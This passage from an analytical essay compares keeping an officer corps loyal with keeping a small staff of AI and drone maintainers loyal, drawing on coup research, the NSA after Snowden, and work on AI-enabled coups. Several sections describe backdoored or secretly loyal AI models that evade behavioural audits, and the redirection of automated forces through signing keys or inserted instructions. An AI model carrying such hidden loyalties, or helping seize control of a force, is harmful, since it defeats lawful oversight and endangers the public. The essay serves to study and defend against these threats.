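# Whether a small engineering staff is easier to keep loyal than an officer corps

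## What officers and maintainers each control

Armed forces and police protect governments, but they can also remove them. A ruler cannot guard a palace or clear a street alone, so he relies on an officer corps, the commissioned commanders whose power depends on other people carrying out their orders. Officers have turned that power against rulers so often that political scientists keep databases of coup attempts. Much of the study of civil-military relations concerns this danger and the measures rulers take to prevent it, which scholars call coup-proofing.

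If drones, robots and surveillance systems come to do the work of soldiers and police, a ruler will rely on fewer people to carry out orders. Those who remain will include maintainers, the engineers and technicians with privileged access to the software, keys or models that control the automated force. A small staff of maintainers might be easier to watch and pay than a large officer corps. But each member might be more dangerous than any colonel, and the person who directs the staff might be more dangerous still. Which of these matters most depends on what officers and maintainers each control.

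### How a coup works

Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, define a military coup as an unconstitutional and open attempt by officers of the regular armed forces to replace the sitting executive. They count 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017. In 229 of them the plotters took power and held it for at least ten days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research institute Forethought on how AI might help a small group seize a state, notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions. Because a few battalions cannot defeat an army, such coups can succeed only if the rest of the army lets them.

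The political scientist Naunihal Singh tried to explain why it does in *Seizing Power* (2014). Older accounts treat a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a sort of election among soldiers, which the more popular side wins. Singh treats it as a coordination game. He defines such games as "situations in which each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's review of the book, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*).

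A colonel whose battalion has no part in a plot must decide whether to join it. If he stands by the government and the plot succeeds, he has backed the losing side and perhaps got his soldiers killed, a loss of *a*. If he joins and the plot fails, he faces a trial for treason, a loss of *b*. Let *p* be the chance he gives the plot. Joining is safer whenever *p* is greater than *b*/(*a* + *b*). If joining a failed plot would be three times as bad for him as opposing a successful one, he joins once he thinks success more than 75 per cent likely. (Singh's own model, the "battle of the sexes", is related to this one. Its players want different outcomes but would rather agree than clash.) But *p* depends mostly on what the other colonels do, and they are making the same calculation about him. The army can therefore settle on obeying the government or on accepting the new rulers, and in either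 case everybody goes along because everybody else does.

A plotter has to move the army from the first to the second, mostly by persuading people about the facts. Plotters seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, describes another tactic from Singh's book. The plotters call the senior commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence as consent.

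Singh conducted many interviews about attempted coups in Ghana. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) reports that most of the officers involved told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They considered their own interests and their responsibility for their soldiers. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that officers would not sacrifice their subordinates for a lost cause, which helps explain why coups are rarely bloody.

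An officer commands people who can refuse, and even the expectation that they will refuse can be enough to stop an operation. In August 1991 the senior Soviet commanders backed a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, and on paper they had far more force than their opponents. But Boris Yeltsin's side spread word that soldiers were deserting the plotters, who became almost certain that their troops would not obey and called off the attack on parliament. The coup collapsed soon afterwards.

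Singh sorted 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 by whether they came from the top of the military (usually generals), the middle (majors to colonels, who run the fighting units) or the bottom (captains and below). He found that the chance of success rose with the rank of the leaders. Albrecht and colleagues found a similar divide in their own data. Attempts by elite officers, meaning those who already belong to the political leadership, succeeded 76.4 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for all other officers.

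Their line between elite and outsiders does not follow rank exactly. They class Nasser's 1952 coup in Egypt with the outsiders, although a general took part, and his 1954 coup with the elite, although he was a colonel, because by then he sat in the ruling junta. Singh would attribute the gap to credibility, because an insider can make victory look like a settled fact. Sutton's (2016) review, also titled *Seizing Power*, raises the possibility that higher rank simply brings more troops and weapons. The percentages cannot settle this, because the 29 per cent figure combines colonels who had battalions with sergeants who had almost no troops or weapons. But the majors and colonels who run the fighting units did worse than generals, who usually don't run them directly, and this counts against Sutton's explanation.

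Singh probably goes too far when he sets belief aside. Orbach, a historian, cites two cases from before 1950, when Singh's data begin. In July 1944 the German conspirators and their enemies both assumed that soldiers would not follow a coup while Hitler lived, and supporters deserted when they learned he had survived. In Tokyo in February 1936 some undecided officers were starting to lean towards the rebels until the emperor, whom both sides regarded as divine, ordered the revolt put down. The Turkish plotters of 2016 captured a television station but still lost, partly because crowds surrounded their tanks. The Strategy Bridge finds a similar problem in one of Singh's own cases, a 1967 attempt in Ghana that he calls a near success. It ended when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters.

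All of this is compatible with the coordination account. In the colonel's calculation, a man who would be ashamed to betray his emperor has a higher *b*, so he needs far better odds before he acts. His conviction also changes *p* if he knows that his colleagues feel as he does.

### How rulers protect themselves from officers

This view of coups makes the usual methods of coup-proofing easier to understand. James Quinlivan described several of them in his 1999 study of Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia, and they are also used well beyond the Middle East.

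A ruler can give key commands to relatives, or to members of his own ethnic or religious group. These officers expect to fall with him, so the colonel's *a* shrinks, because he gains little from joining the winning side if the winners will shoot him anyway. The ruler can also build a second armed force alongside the regular army, which Erica De Bruin and other political scientists call counterbalancing. The second force may fight the plotters, and its existence makes it hard for them to claim that everyone has joined. Several intelligence agencies with overlapping duties that watch one another give similar protection at an earlier stage of a plot.

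Rotation moves commanders between posts before they build a personal following or learn which neighbouring commanders they can trust. Purges remove the officers most able to lead a plot, and are easier to carry out where many candidates want the vacant posts. Selectorate theory, a model of how rulers keep their supporters, expresses this relation as a ratio.

Each method has a drawback. Armies led by relatives and loyalists tend to fight badly. Attempts to build an army around one ethnic group have provoked violent resistance from officers who stood to lose. A ruler's guard can also turn on him, as the Praetorians did on several Roman emperors.

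All these measures act on people who command other people, by changing whom an officer trusts, what he expects of his peers and what he would lose. They have very little effect on the machinery that an automated force runs on.

### What a maintainer controls

A general whose subordinates all stop obeying him has only a pistol. A maintainer does not lose power in the same way, because a machine checks whether an instruction is valid, not whether the sender will win.

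Software updates are the clearest case. The operator of a drone fleet will want to send fixes and changes over a network instead of visiting every machine. To stop an enemy from doing the same, the drones accept only software with a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but any drone can check. Whoever controls that key and the means of distribution can change the whole fleet's behavior almost at once.

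Orders need similar protection. A drone uses cryptographic keys to distinguish its commander's orders from forgeries. A maintainer who runs the key system could leak a key, letting an outsider send orders that the drone accepts, or replace a key without telling the commander, causing the drone to reject his orders.

Access permissions determine which headquarters may send which drones where, and which officer may authorise fire. Officially the list of permissions follows the chain of command, but an administrator edits it day to day. An officer whose entry disappears keeps his rank but cannot command his force until someone restores the entry.

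Where a force runs on AI models, much of the models' behaviour comes from examples and feedback during training, and engineers cannot reliably read it off afterwards as they could from code. People who choose the data and run the training could try to build in a hidden loyalty, a disposition to secretly serve someone's interests. Forethought thinks this would most likely be done for an executive at a leading AI company, though it also mentions senior employees and foreign adversaries. In April 2025 it judged that building such a loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed would be very difficult because it took so much technical labour, and it expected this to become easier as AI systems took over that labour. It thought a cruder method might already be possible, a trojan that changes a model's behaviour on a few rare inputs.

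Finally, logs record who did what and when. Investigators will start with them to find out who signed an update or changed a permission, so a maintainer who can edit the logs can hide misuse of everything else.

These powers all involve leverage, meaning how much of a force one person can leak, disable or redirect without anyone else's help. An officer can't redirect a brigade without its cooperation, but a maintainer who holds the signing key could, with some luck, redirect a force alone in an afternoon if no other safeguard is in place.

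Leverage does not give a maintainer the ability to rule. A maintainer who grounds every drone in the country has disarmed the government, but somebody still has to replace it. The poor record of officers outside the political elite suggests that this is hard for a person whom no one expects to see in charge. A maintainer may be far better placed to hand the force to somebody else. Davidson told AXRP that secret control of perhaps 10 per cent of a robot force could be enough if the other 90 per cent were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. This would work like Singh's coup, except that the bystanders would stay out of it by design, so nobody would need to bluff them.

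The standard precaution against a person with this much leverage is the two-person rule, or dual authorisation, which requires two authorised people to approve a sensitive action. If the rule is only a policy, a maintainer with full technical access can ignore it. It can also be built into the system by splitting the signing power into two shares that work only together, and having the machines reject any update made without both shares.

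If exactly two people hold shares, neither can approve an update alone, but either can block every update by refusing. If any two of ten holders suffice, nine would have to refuse together to block an update, but a dishonest holder has nine possible accomplices instead of one. The second person must also understand what he is approving, because an engineer who signs whatever his colleague sends him satisfies the rule without adding any protection.

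### Loyal to whom

Rulers and constitutional lawyers both want loyal forces, but rulers may mean forces that obey the person in power, while lawyers may mean forces that obey only lawful authority. Both kinds of loyalty produce the same conduct as long as the ruler gives lawful orders, so nobody can easily tell which kind a soldier or an engineer has.

In what political scientists call a self-coup or executive coup, someone already in office removes the legal limits on his power. Davidson argued on AXRP that an American president who tried this would get little help from the armed forces, because their members are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be as well. But he thought it might be entirely legal, under current law, to program military robots to follow the commander-in-chief.

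Suppose a state's security robots carry a software check that rejects orders to fire on peaceful demonstrators, and its maintainers will not remove it without a court's approval. A president who fears for his position dismisses them as unreliable and hires engineers who will do as he asks. By his standard this is good coup-proofing, because the new staff will not plot against him and there is less risk that someone turns the robots on his palace. But he has also removed the last people who would have refused him. Replacing the maintainers secures loyalty to the president but weakens loyalty to the constitution, and making the engineers more reliable by his standard would not make up for that.

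Whether a small staff is "easier to keep loyal" is therefore two questions. An answer that comforts a dictator may alarm everyone he governs.

### Who counts as staff

One objection to the idea of replacing an officer corps with a few hundred engineers is that automated forces take enormous numbers of people to build. An amateur estimate from an online discussion in the early 2010s assumed that a robot army would need as many programmers as Microsoft then employed (97,811) and as many engineers and factory workers as Boeing (171,700), or about 270,000 people in total. The estimate compared this with the 120 million Americans fit for military service, a share of 0.22 per cent. That percentage makes the workforce look too small, because no country fields an army of 120 million. Compared with a force of 2.7 million, there would be one builder for every ten soldiers.

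Unmanned machines still need people to keep them running. The US Air Force has estimated that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours takes about 168 people, compared with fewer than 100 for an F-16 fighter mission. The drone stays up much longer, so it may still need less labour per hour of flight. Its staff fuel, arm and repair it, and look at what it sends back. These figures are old, and a better machine might need fewer people.

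These numbers mainly help show whom the question leaves out. Factory workers who assemble airframes and technicians who load missiles can refuse to work, and a strike by thousands of them could eventually stop a force. Like soldiers' power to refuse, this older kind of check depends on many people acting together. One such worker acting alone affects only one or a few machines. The worry about maintainers concerns the far smaller group who hold signing keys, administer permissions, run training or control the logs.

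The size of that group depends on how the systems are designed, and "a few hundred" is an assumption. A military with 20 separate automated systems, each with five people who can sign updates, five administrators and five people who run the training, would have 300 maintainers. If everything ran on one common platform with the same arrangement, there would be only 15, each with access to the whole force. Forethought instead recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers, and says no single person should direct enough of it to stage a coup. This is a form of counterbalancing applied to suppliers, and it would mean more maintainers with less leverage each.

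Not all maintainers will work for the state. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are driving AI. A maintainer whom a ruler wants to vet, rotate or dismiss may therefore work for a company instead of the state.

### How much of this exists already

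Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, describe militaries that are becoming more automated but in which people still make most decisions. The number of autonomous weapons systems continues to rise. Defence contractors have built command software that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes to soldiers "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The same contractors have formed partnerships with AI companies, so Fujimoto and Benz think the most capable general-purpose models will probably come to augment these tools. Much of their evidence comes from the contractors' own announcements, which show what is on sale more reliably than what units use every day.

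The Pentagon's largest programme of this kind is meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services, using AI to sort information and speed up decisions. One of its stated aims is to include nuclear command and control. The programme seems to be at an early stage. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, was still recommending that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide its investments and measure progress.

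Where software already decides which drone goes where, its administrators have some of the powers described above over some of the force. The larger change, in which machines replace the troops whose refusal can stop a coup, has not happened yet. Forethought wrote in 2025 that its scenarios for loyal robot armies depend on AI much more advanced than what existed then, and on militaries choosing to deploy it. Automating the police is further off still. Cameras and databases help police find people, but human officers still make the arrests and hold back the crowds, and any of them can refuse.

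## The case that a small staff is easier to keep loyal

A ruler with 10,000 officers cannot know most of them. They serve in garrisons he never visits and make friends he never hears about. If an automated force needed only 300 maintainers, he could learn every name, investigate each one thoroughly, and pay them all well. They would work in a few buildings, on computers that record what they do. None of them would command troops, so an engineer he dismissed could not lead soldiers against him. If he stopped trusting the whole group, he could replace it without removing the army's leaders.

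These advantages concern loyalty to the ruler. A government that wanted maintainers loyal to the constitution could investigate and pay them the same way, but it would have to look for different people.

An early version of the argument appears in a reader's comment on Duck of Minerva's *autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (2016), an article by the researcher Heather Roff on why authoritarian rulers would want autonomous weapons for use at home. The commenter imagined a stage nearer than full automation, in which riot-control robots still need many people to supervise them remotely. These operators would be fewer than the police they replaced, and their superiors could watch them more closely through digital records. They would also be less willing to sacrifice themselves in combat, and they would sit unarmed in a few places. The commenter thought "a few armed loyalists" could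 therefore manage many operators, letting a regime survive with a smaller loyal force.

The comment is about operators, and armed guards would work less well on maintainers. An operator disobeys by refusing to steer his robot or by steering it somewhere else, and a supervisor watching the same screen can see that. A maintainer's sabotage looks like his ordinary work, so a guard can keep him at his desk but can't tell what he is doing there. The ruler would have to rely mostly on the digital records.

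Gathering the staff in a few places also makes them easier to capture. Coup plotters might need to seize only the building where the holders of the signing keys work, and the armed loyalists guarding it would be best placed to do so.

### Checking everyone on the list

In 2013 the US National Security Agency tried to shrink its technical staff for security reasons. Edward Snowden, a contractor and one of about 1,000 system administrators running the agency's networks, had just leaked a large number of classified documents. That August, The Fiscal Times reported that the agency's director, Keith Alexander, had told a conference he meant to cut the administrators by about 90 per cent and automate much of their work.

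In *Protecting Against Leakers*, an essay from the same month, the security writer Bruce Schneier thought Alexander had the right idea too late. He considered limiting the number of trusted people an organisation's best defence, partly because the other defences are expensive. He put the cost of clearing one person for top-secret work at about $4,000. At that price, clearing 300 maintainers would cost a government $1.2 million, and clearing 10,000 officers would cost $40 million.

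Dave Banerjee (2026) makes a similar argument from small numbers in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* He worries that someone will train an AI model to be secretly loyal to one person, and he counts who that person might be. Senior officials in hostile states, the United States and allied countries, together with the heads of AI companies, come to about 25 high-priority names. If he includes every technical insider at the leading companies, he gets perhaps 500 to 2,000 lower-priority names. He calls either number tractably small because auditors could test whether a model favours each person on the list.

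Banerjee counts suspects, many of them at AI companies, and his figures don't show how many maintainers a military would need. His reasoning partly carries over, since investigators can check everybody when the list of suspects is short. But auditors can run a test for 2,000 names on a computer and repeat it after every update. Background checks on 2,000 people require investigators, and the findings go out of date as people run up debts or change their minds about the government.

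All of this assumes that the ruler has a complete list, and the NSA did not have one. In August 2016 the Department of Defense Inspector General published an audit of the agency's reforms after Snowden's leak. It found that before the reforms, the agency did not know how many people had privileged access to its systems. Officials said they had kept track of them by hand in a spreadsheet they no longer had. A separate list of the people allowed to move data on removable media had become corrupted in the months before the leak.

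After the leak the agency revoked some users' privileged access and made them apply by email to get it back. In July 2013 it recorded the task of reducing the number of privileged users as complete, but the auditors found that the number then rose steadily until May 2016. The government blacked out the counts in the released audit, so outsiders cannot tell how large the increase was.

The NSA is far bigger than the staff of one automated force, and it kept some of its promises. The auditors accepted that it had counted its system administrators, a narrower group, and had taken privileged access from people who did not need it. But the agency's explanation for its difficulties would also apply to a military. It told the auditors that its needs changed daily, and that its systems and the people who ran them had to change too. A ruler may start with 300 maintainers and find, after three years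 of new drones and urgent repairs, that 900 people have access. To keep the number down, he would have to refuse requests from commanders who need something fixed.

### What the records show

A colonel can sound out a neighbouring commander about a plot without leaving a record. Maintainers can also plot in private, but to act on it, one of them eventually has to do something on a computer, which can record it.

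Banerjee thinks that planting a hidden loyalty will probably be too hard for a lone researcher, so the attacker will direct an automated AI researcher to do the technical work. The attacker would then have to explain what he wanted in nearly ordinary language, in enough detail for the system to carry it out. Defenders could look for the plot by reading what people type to the AI, which Banerjee expects to be much easier than working out what a very capable AI is trying to do.

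Monitoring the maintainers works only if somebody keeps the records, protects them from the maintainers, and reads them. Three years after Snowden's leaks, the Inspector General's auditors found that the NSA had still not fully introduced the technology it had planned for monitoring privileged users. Banerjee is not confident that AI companies have the monitoring and logging his argument depends on.

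The logs might also show the ruler nothing until a maintainer has begun to act. Officers, by contrast, have to recruit one another, so secret police who infiltrate a discontented group can arrest its members before any soldier leaves his barracks. If the system holds every change for a day before it takes effect, a reviewer would still have time to stop the maintainer. Otherwise, the logs would serve mainly as evidence at his trial.

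### What $50 million buys

In an invented example, a state spends $50 million a year on keeping the people who control its forces loyal. Spread over 10,000 officers, the money comes to $5,000 each, and one clearance would use up $4,000 of that at Schneier's price. Spread over 300 maintainers, it comes to about $167,000 each, enough for the clearance and a second salary.

A ruler can afford closer supervision of a small engineering staff than of an officer corps. Schneier warned that the two-person rule can double what an organisation spends on staff. If an engineer costs $150,000 a year, giving every maintainer a full-time partner would cost $45 million, leaving $5 million of the state's $50 million budget. Giving each of the 10,000 officers a partner at the same price would cost $1.5 billion, or 30 times the budget.

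The result depends heavily on the headcount. If 3,000 people have privileged access, the share falls to about $17,000 each. It also depends on finding partners who understand the work. A retired detective might notice that a maintainer has gambling debts, but he would not notice a few hundred bad examples in a training set of several million. An engineer skilled enough to spot them could probably also insert them. If the ruler gives 300 such engineers the same access as the people they watch, he has to keep 600 people loyal instead of 300. He would do better to let the partners see and veto every change but make none themselves, though they could still use the veto to hold up repairs.

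The ruler could also spend the money on higher pay. Prompted by a reader, Schneier added a note to his essay agreeing that better-paid people are less likely to betray their employer. That seems right for someone tempted by a bribe, but it is less clear for someone who objects to what the force is doing. Schneier advised organisations afraid of whistleblowers not to do things they would not want to read about on a front page, and a ruler who plans to use robots against demonstrators cannot follow that advice. Higher pay could keep some of the staff quiet, but it would probably work least well on those most loyal to the constitution.

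### People who command nobody

João Goulart, the president of Brazil from 1961 to 1964, tried to protect himself by choosing his generals. Earlier presidents had also faced officers willing to overthrow the government and had put men they trusted in the important commands. Goulart's version became known as his "military apparatus", and in September 1963 he put General Argemiro de Assis Brasil in charge of his military staff to organise it. By the end of March 1964, generals the government considered loyal held the main commands, and many of the suspected plotters were in the reserves or in posts without troops.

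The apparatus collapsed within days of the coup's start. Amaury Kruel, a personal friend of the president, commanded the Second Army in São Paulo and took it over to the rebels. The commanders of the Fourth Army in Recife and the Third Army in Porto Alegre also joined them. The remaining army commander, in Rio de Janeiro, sent troops against the rebellion, but he lost support and gave up by the afternoon of 1 April. A loyal general took over in Porto Alegre, but most of his divisions were soon in revolt.

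Goulart had concentrated on appointing generals, but generals depend on the officers beneath them. Carlos de Meira Mattos, then a colonel, said afterwards that "from Lieutenant colonel on down, everyone was with us." The appointments also made enemies, since most of the generals who took part in the coup had been in line for promotions that Goulart gave to others.

A ruler who depends on maintainers would escape much of this trouble. There are no middle ranks between him and the people who run the system, so he does not have to win over a hierarchy to be sure of those at the top. An engineer he turns down for a job never gets access to the force, whereas a general he passes over keeps his friends and may keep his division. Once the ruler has revoked a maintainer's access, a single police officer can arrest the maintainer, who commands nobody. This seems to me the strongest argument for a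 small staff, although it depends on the ruler acting first.

Brazil gives less support to the idea that a ruler can judge a small group accurately. Goulart had only four army commanders to choose, and three of them went over to the rebels. Two had joined the conspiracy before the revolt began. One was his friend Kruel, who had taken part in a public officers' manifesto against Goulart in 1954. If a president can misjudge a friend with that record, he can also misjudge an engineer he knows mainly from a file. Some historians doubt that Goulart's military apparatus was ever much more than a name, and Assis Brasil later denied that it had existed. But the government and its opponents both took it seriously at the time, and the plotters expected much more resistance than they met.

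### The size of a purge

Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 shows how large a purge of the armed forces can become. The General Staff counted 8,651 participants, about 1.5 per cent of its personnel, according to Daily Sabah's *Turkish military says just 1.5 percent of armed forces involved* (2016). The newspaper supports the government, but the independent outlet Bianet reported the same figures. The total includes 1,676 conscripts and 1,214 cadets, leaving 5,761 others.

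The purge that followed was much larger. Ten years later, the defence minister said that the armed forces had dismissed 24,008 people, or nearly three for every participant (Daily Sabah, *Turkish defense chief says military stronger as FETÖ purge continues*). *Turkey's post-coup crackdown, 10 years on*, published by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, an advocacy group run by exiles, puts the number at 26,206. The 2,198 retired personnel who the minister said had also lost their ranks seem to account for the whole difference. *Türkiye's senior military ranks rebuilt over decade* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that the number of generals and admirals fell from 325 to 206 and has only recently passed its old level.

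Security alone may not explain these numbers. The government blamed the coup on followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, who it said had spent decades placing members in military schools. Gülen's movement denies taking part. The Stockholm Center for Freedom says officials dismissed people on broad and vague criteria, often before any investigation, and reports that critics believe the government used the purge to install its own supporters. But a large officer corps makes it tempting to purge by category, because investigating tens of thousands of careers one at a time takes years. A ruler could investigate 300 maintainers individually. Even if he dismissed them all, that would be about one-eightieth of the number the Turkish armed forces dismissed.

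Turkey's fighter pilots, though, show that headcount can be a poor measure of the damage a purge does. Only about two dozen F-16 pilots joined the coup, flying eleven aircraft, according to the Atlantic Council's *Turkey's fighter pilot problems*. In the days afterwards the air force purged more than 300, most of them with years of experience, and its ratio of pilots to F-16s fell from more than 1.25 to 0.8. That September it publicly appealed for former combat pilots to return, according to Dawn's *Depleted by coup, Turkish air force seeks to lure back seasoned pilots*. In 2026 the defence minister said that recruitment and training had largely made up the shortage.

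These 300 pilots were a little over one per cent of everyone the armed forces dismissed, and the example above has the same number of maintainers. An air force with 0.8 pilots for each jet can still fly most of its jets, but a military that dismissed all 300 of its maintainers at once might have nobody left who could issue a safe update. A ruler would therefore probably have to replace them a few at a time. The remaining maintainers would know they were going to be replaced, and they would still have their access.

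### Friendships and grievances

Three hundred engineers who work in the same few buildings will know one another. Many may have studied together, and a manager may have hired his former colleagues. If the ruler cancels their bonuses or orders them to remove a safeguard, they will all hear about it the same morning and discuss it at lunch. Investigators who clear them one by one learn whether each is in debt or has suspicious contacts, but not what the group would do after an order that most of them found shameful.

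Officers have friendships and grievances too, as Goulart found. But a large officer corps usually also contains rivalries, between army and navy or between officers who were promoted and those who were not, and rulers have long exploited them. A small technical staff may have few rivalries for a ruler to exploit. Rotation would also be harder. A colonel can move to another garrison and do much the same job, but an engineer who moves to an unfamiliar system may be useless for months, and the move won't separate him from his friends if every system is in the same building.

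Cutting a staff can itself create a grievance. When Alexander announced his 90 per cent cut, one reader of Schneier's essay questioned the wisdom of "deliberately angering insiders and tossing them out". The administrators who expected to lose their jobs still had access when they heard the news. A ruler who automates an existing force has to face this problem during the transition, unlike one who starts with a small staff.

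He could try counterbalancing here too, with separate teams that run different systems and check one another's work. The teams might then compete for his favour, and a grievance in one would not automatically spread to the others. But he would have more people to vet and pay from the same budget.

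## The case that each maintainer is a greater danger

A ruler who replaces 10,000 officers with 300 maintainers has fewer people to watch, but any one maintainer may be able to affect more of the force alone than any colonel could.

The argument rests on four claims. One change can reach every unit, because all the machines take their software from the same source. A machine carries out any valid order, lawful or not. The maintainer doesn't need many conspirators, and others may not notice what he has done until it matters.

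A few maintainers can be a greater danger than many officers if each can do much more damage. Suppose one officer acting alone could disable a thousandth of a force, and one maintainer could disable all of it. If officers and maintainers are equally likely to turn on the ruler, he should expect 30 times as much damage from 300 maintainers as from 10,000 officers. To make the risks equal, he would have to make each maintainer one-thirtieth as likely to turn as an officer, or redesign the system so that no maintainer could disable more than about 3 per cent of the force.

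The example counts only what people do alone, so it understates the danger from officers, who rarely act alone. General Kruel was dangerous to Goulart because many of the officers beneath him wanted the coup too. But the secret police get more chances to hear of a plot as it spreads through an army, and they have no chance to hear of a plan that a maintainer has told nobody about.

### Leaking, disabling and redirecting

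Officers and maintainers are most alike when it comes to leaking. A staff officer can photograph a war plan and hand it to a foreign embassy alone. A system administrator can usually copy more, and from offices he has never worked in, as Snowden did. The bigger difference is that a maintainer can leak a signing key, which lets an enemy change what the force does, not just learn what it plans to do. A government that discovers the theft can issue a new key, but it has to get that key to every drone before the enemy uses the old one to install his own software.

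An officer who wants to disable part of a force can order his battalion to stay in barracks. His superior can then dismiss him and put his deputy in charge, and the neighbouring battalions will carry on. A maintainer could ground a whole drone fleet with one bad update, or lock everyone else out of the system that controls it. If the update also stopped the drones from accepting further updates, technicians would have to repair each one in person, which could take weeks in a large force.

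The gap between a maintainer and an officer is widest for redirecting forces, because an officer cannot do it alone. Even the senior Soviet commanders of 1991 gave up their attack on parliament because they expected their troops to disobey. A maintainer with the right keys could redirect a drone fleet without relying on anyone's obedience. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the challenges that very rapid AI progress could bring, lists instructions inserted by insiders among the ways someone could take over an AI-controlled military, and names people at the companies that build such a military as a possible source of the danger. A footnote explains that redirecting matters so much more than disabling because most attacks only destroy a country's military power, while a cyber-attack can transfer that power to the attacker.

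Redirecting a fleet is also harder than grounding it, which has to succeed only once. A maintainer who redirects the drones has to keep choosing where they go and what they attack while other people try to revoke his access, and few engineers have any experience of command. He would therefore probably be working for somebody who does.

In *AI Integrity*, a report on secret tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judge such tampering by insiders "moderately likely". They consider foreign states the most likely culprits, but the two groups overlap, since a foreign intelligence service may recruit an employee. They expect the threat of prison to deter some insiders, but think those who do act are more likely to succeed than outsiders because they already have access and know the system. They worry about junior engineers partly because an engineer who works on the training data every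 day attracts little notice, unlike an executive who asks for unusual access. The report gives no count of past cases to support these judgments.

The same leverage can also serve the constitution. If a president orders his drones to fire on a lawful demonstration, an engineer who grounds them endangers the ruler but protects everyone else, and he can do it without a general strike or mutiny. But an engineer who merely believes that an election was fraudulent has the same power, and he can use it without any colleague's agreement.

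### Petrograd in 1917

In a 1931 book on the technique of the coup d'état, the Italian writer Curzio Malaparte argued that a few people with technical knowledge could take a state without first defeating its army. One chapter, *The Bolshevik Coup d'Etat and Trotsky's Tactics of Insurrection, 1917*, credits the Bolshevik seizure of Petrograd to about a thousand workmen, soldiers and sailors under Leon Trotsky.

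Alexander Kerensky, who led the provisional government, had 20,000 men he could count on in the city and used them mainly to guard palaces, ministries and the military headquarters. In Malaparte's telling, Trotsky thought the key to controlling the state was its technical services, meaning the power stations, telephone and telegraph exchanges, railway stations, gasworks and water mains. His men spent ten days wandering unarmed through these sites to learn their layout. Two engineers helped sailors study the city's pipes and cables so that they could cut off a district within minutes. The two squads assigned to one railway station had 25 soldiers, two sailors and ten railwaymen. The main power station had no guard. When three sailors turned up, the manager asked whether they were the guards he had been requesting for five days, and they took over its defence.

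Trotsky rejected this account in a 1932 speech in Copenhagen, *In Defence Of October*. He said the conversations Malaparte had written for him and Lenin were invented from beginning to end, and he asked why successful revolutions were so rare if a few technical recipes were enough. He thought the Bolsheviks won because the war had become intolerable, peasants were in revolt across more than three-quarters of the country, and a party was ready to lead them. He compared the party to an obstetrician, who can deliver a child only if the mother is already carrying one.

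As a Marxist, Trotsky had reasons to prefer an explanation that credited the masses. His question about rarity also fits revolutions better than coups, since almost half of the coup attempts since 1950 have succeeded. But those plotters were officers, most of whom had troops or could hope to win some over, so their record does little to support Malaparte's argument either.

Malaparte's chapter unintentionally gives Trotsky some support. A day after Trotsky's men had taken the technical services, the government still sat in the Winter Palace, and many people in the city did not believe a coup had happened. Malaparte has Trotsky explain that he could not attack earlier because "I had to give the soldiers time to come over to our side." Even in this version, holding the power stations was not enough, and Trotsky, like Singh's plotters, also needed the garrison to stay out of the fight.

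Edward Luttwak's handbook *Coup d'État* (1968) is closer to Trotsky on this point, although it is about coups rather than mass uprisings. In the chapter *The Strategy of the Coup d'État*, Luttwak writes that the plotters' real achievement is neutralising the armed forces, which usually goes unnoticed, before they seize a few buildings and arrest some politicians. Those later steps only appear to bring down the government. The plotters then have to carry out many operations at almost the same time, because a delay gives opponents a chance to gather. That takes many trained people, and the army is usually the only place to find them.

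Luttwak also describes technical workers who stopped an army. When General Lavr Kornilov marched on Petrograd in August 1917, the railwaymen's union refused to run the trains meant to carry his soldiers, and Luttwak thinks this played a decisive part in his defeat. After the Bolsheviks took power, the same union threatened to strand the troops Kerensky hoped to return with. This was disabling in the sense used here, but it required a whole union, since one driver who refused to work would have delayed only one train. It also worked only because the soldiers were outside the capital, and the union could have done little about troops already there.

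A person who held a power station in 1917 could darken the palace, but he still needed soldiers to storm it, and they could refuse. If the soldiers were machines, the system commanding them would itself be a technical service, and someone who controlled it would have the force that Trotsky was waiting for. He would also not need the many recruits that Luttwak thought necessary for doing many things at once, since one update can reach a thousand drones as easily as ten. Malaparte was probably wrong about Petrograd, but his theory would fit a fully automated force much better.

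### What an inspection can miss

A ruler who has experts read the code before the machines receive it can still fail to catch a disloyal maintainer. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Programmers write instructions in a form that people can read, and a compiler translates them into a form that a computer can run. Thompson described how he could alter a compiler to do two extra things. When it translated the program that checks passwords, it would add a secret way in, and when it translated a new version of the compiler, it would add both alterations to that version. He could then delete every trace of the alterations from the readable code. An inspector could read all of that code, find nothing wrong, translate it again with the altered compiler and end up with the same secret way in.

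Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust a program by examining its code, and that people who use software are trusting those who made it. This is a worse problem for a ruler than having to trust officers. A general can hide his opinions but not a battalion, whereas the best inspectors may miss something in a maintainer's work even when they can see all of it.

In 2005 the computer scientist David Wheeler showed that inspectors can expose the trick by translating the same code with a second compiler and checking whether the results match. This works if the same person has not corrupted both compilers, and someone has to take the trouble to do it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that demonstration AI models with hidden loyalties already exist and can escape audits that examine only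 a model's behaviour.

### What individual maintainers have done

No maintainer is publicly known to have turned an automated army on anyone. The nearest evidence comes from cases involving a city's computer network, a manufacturer and a chatbot, in which people with the privileged access normal for their jobs did things their employers had not approved.

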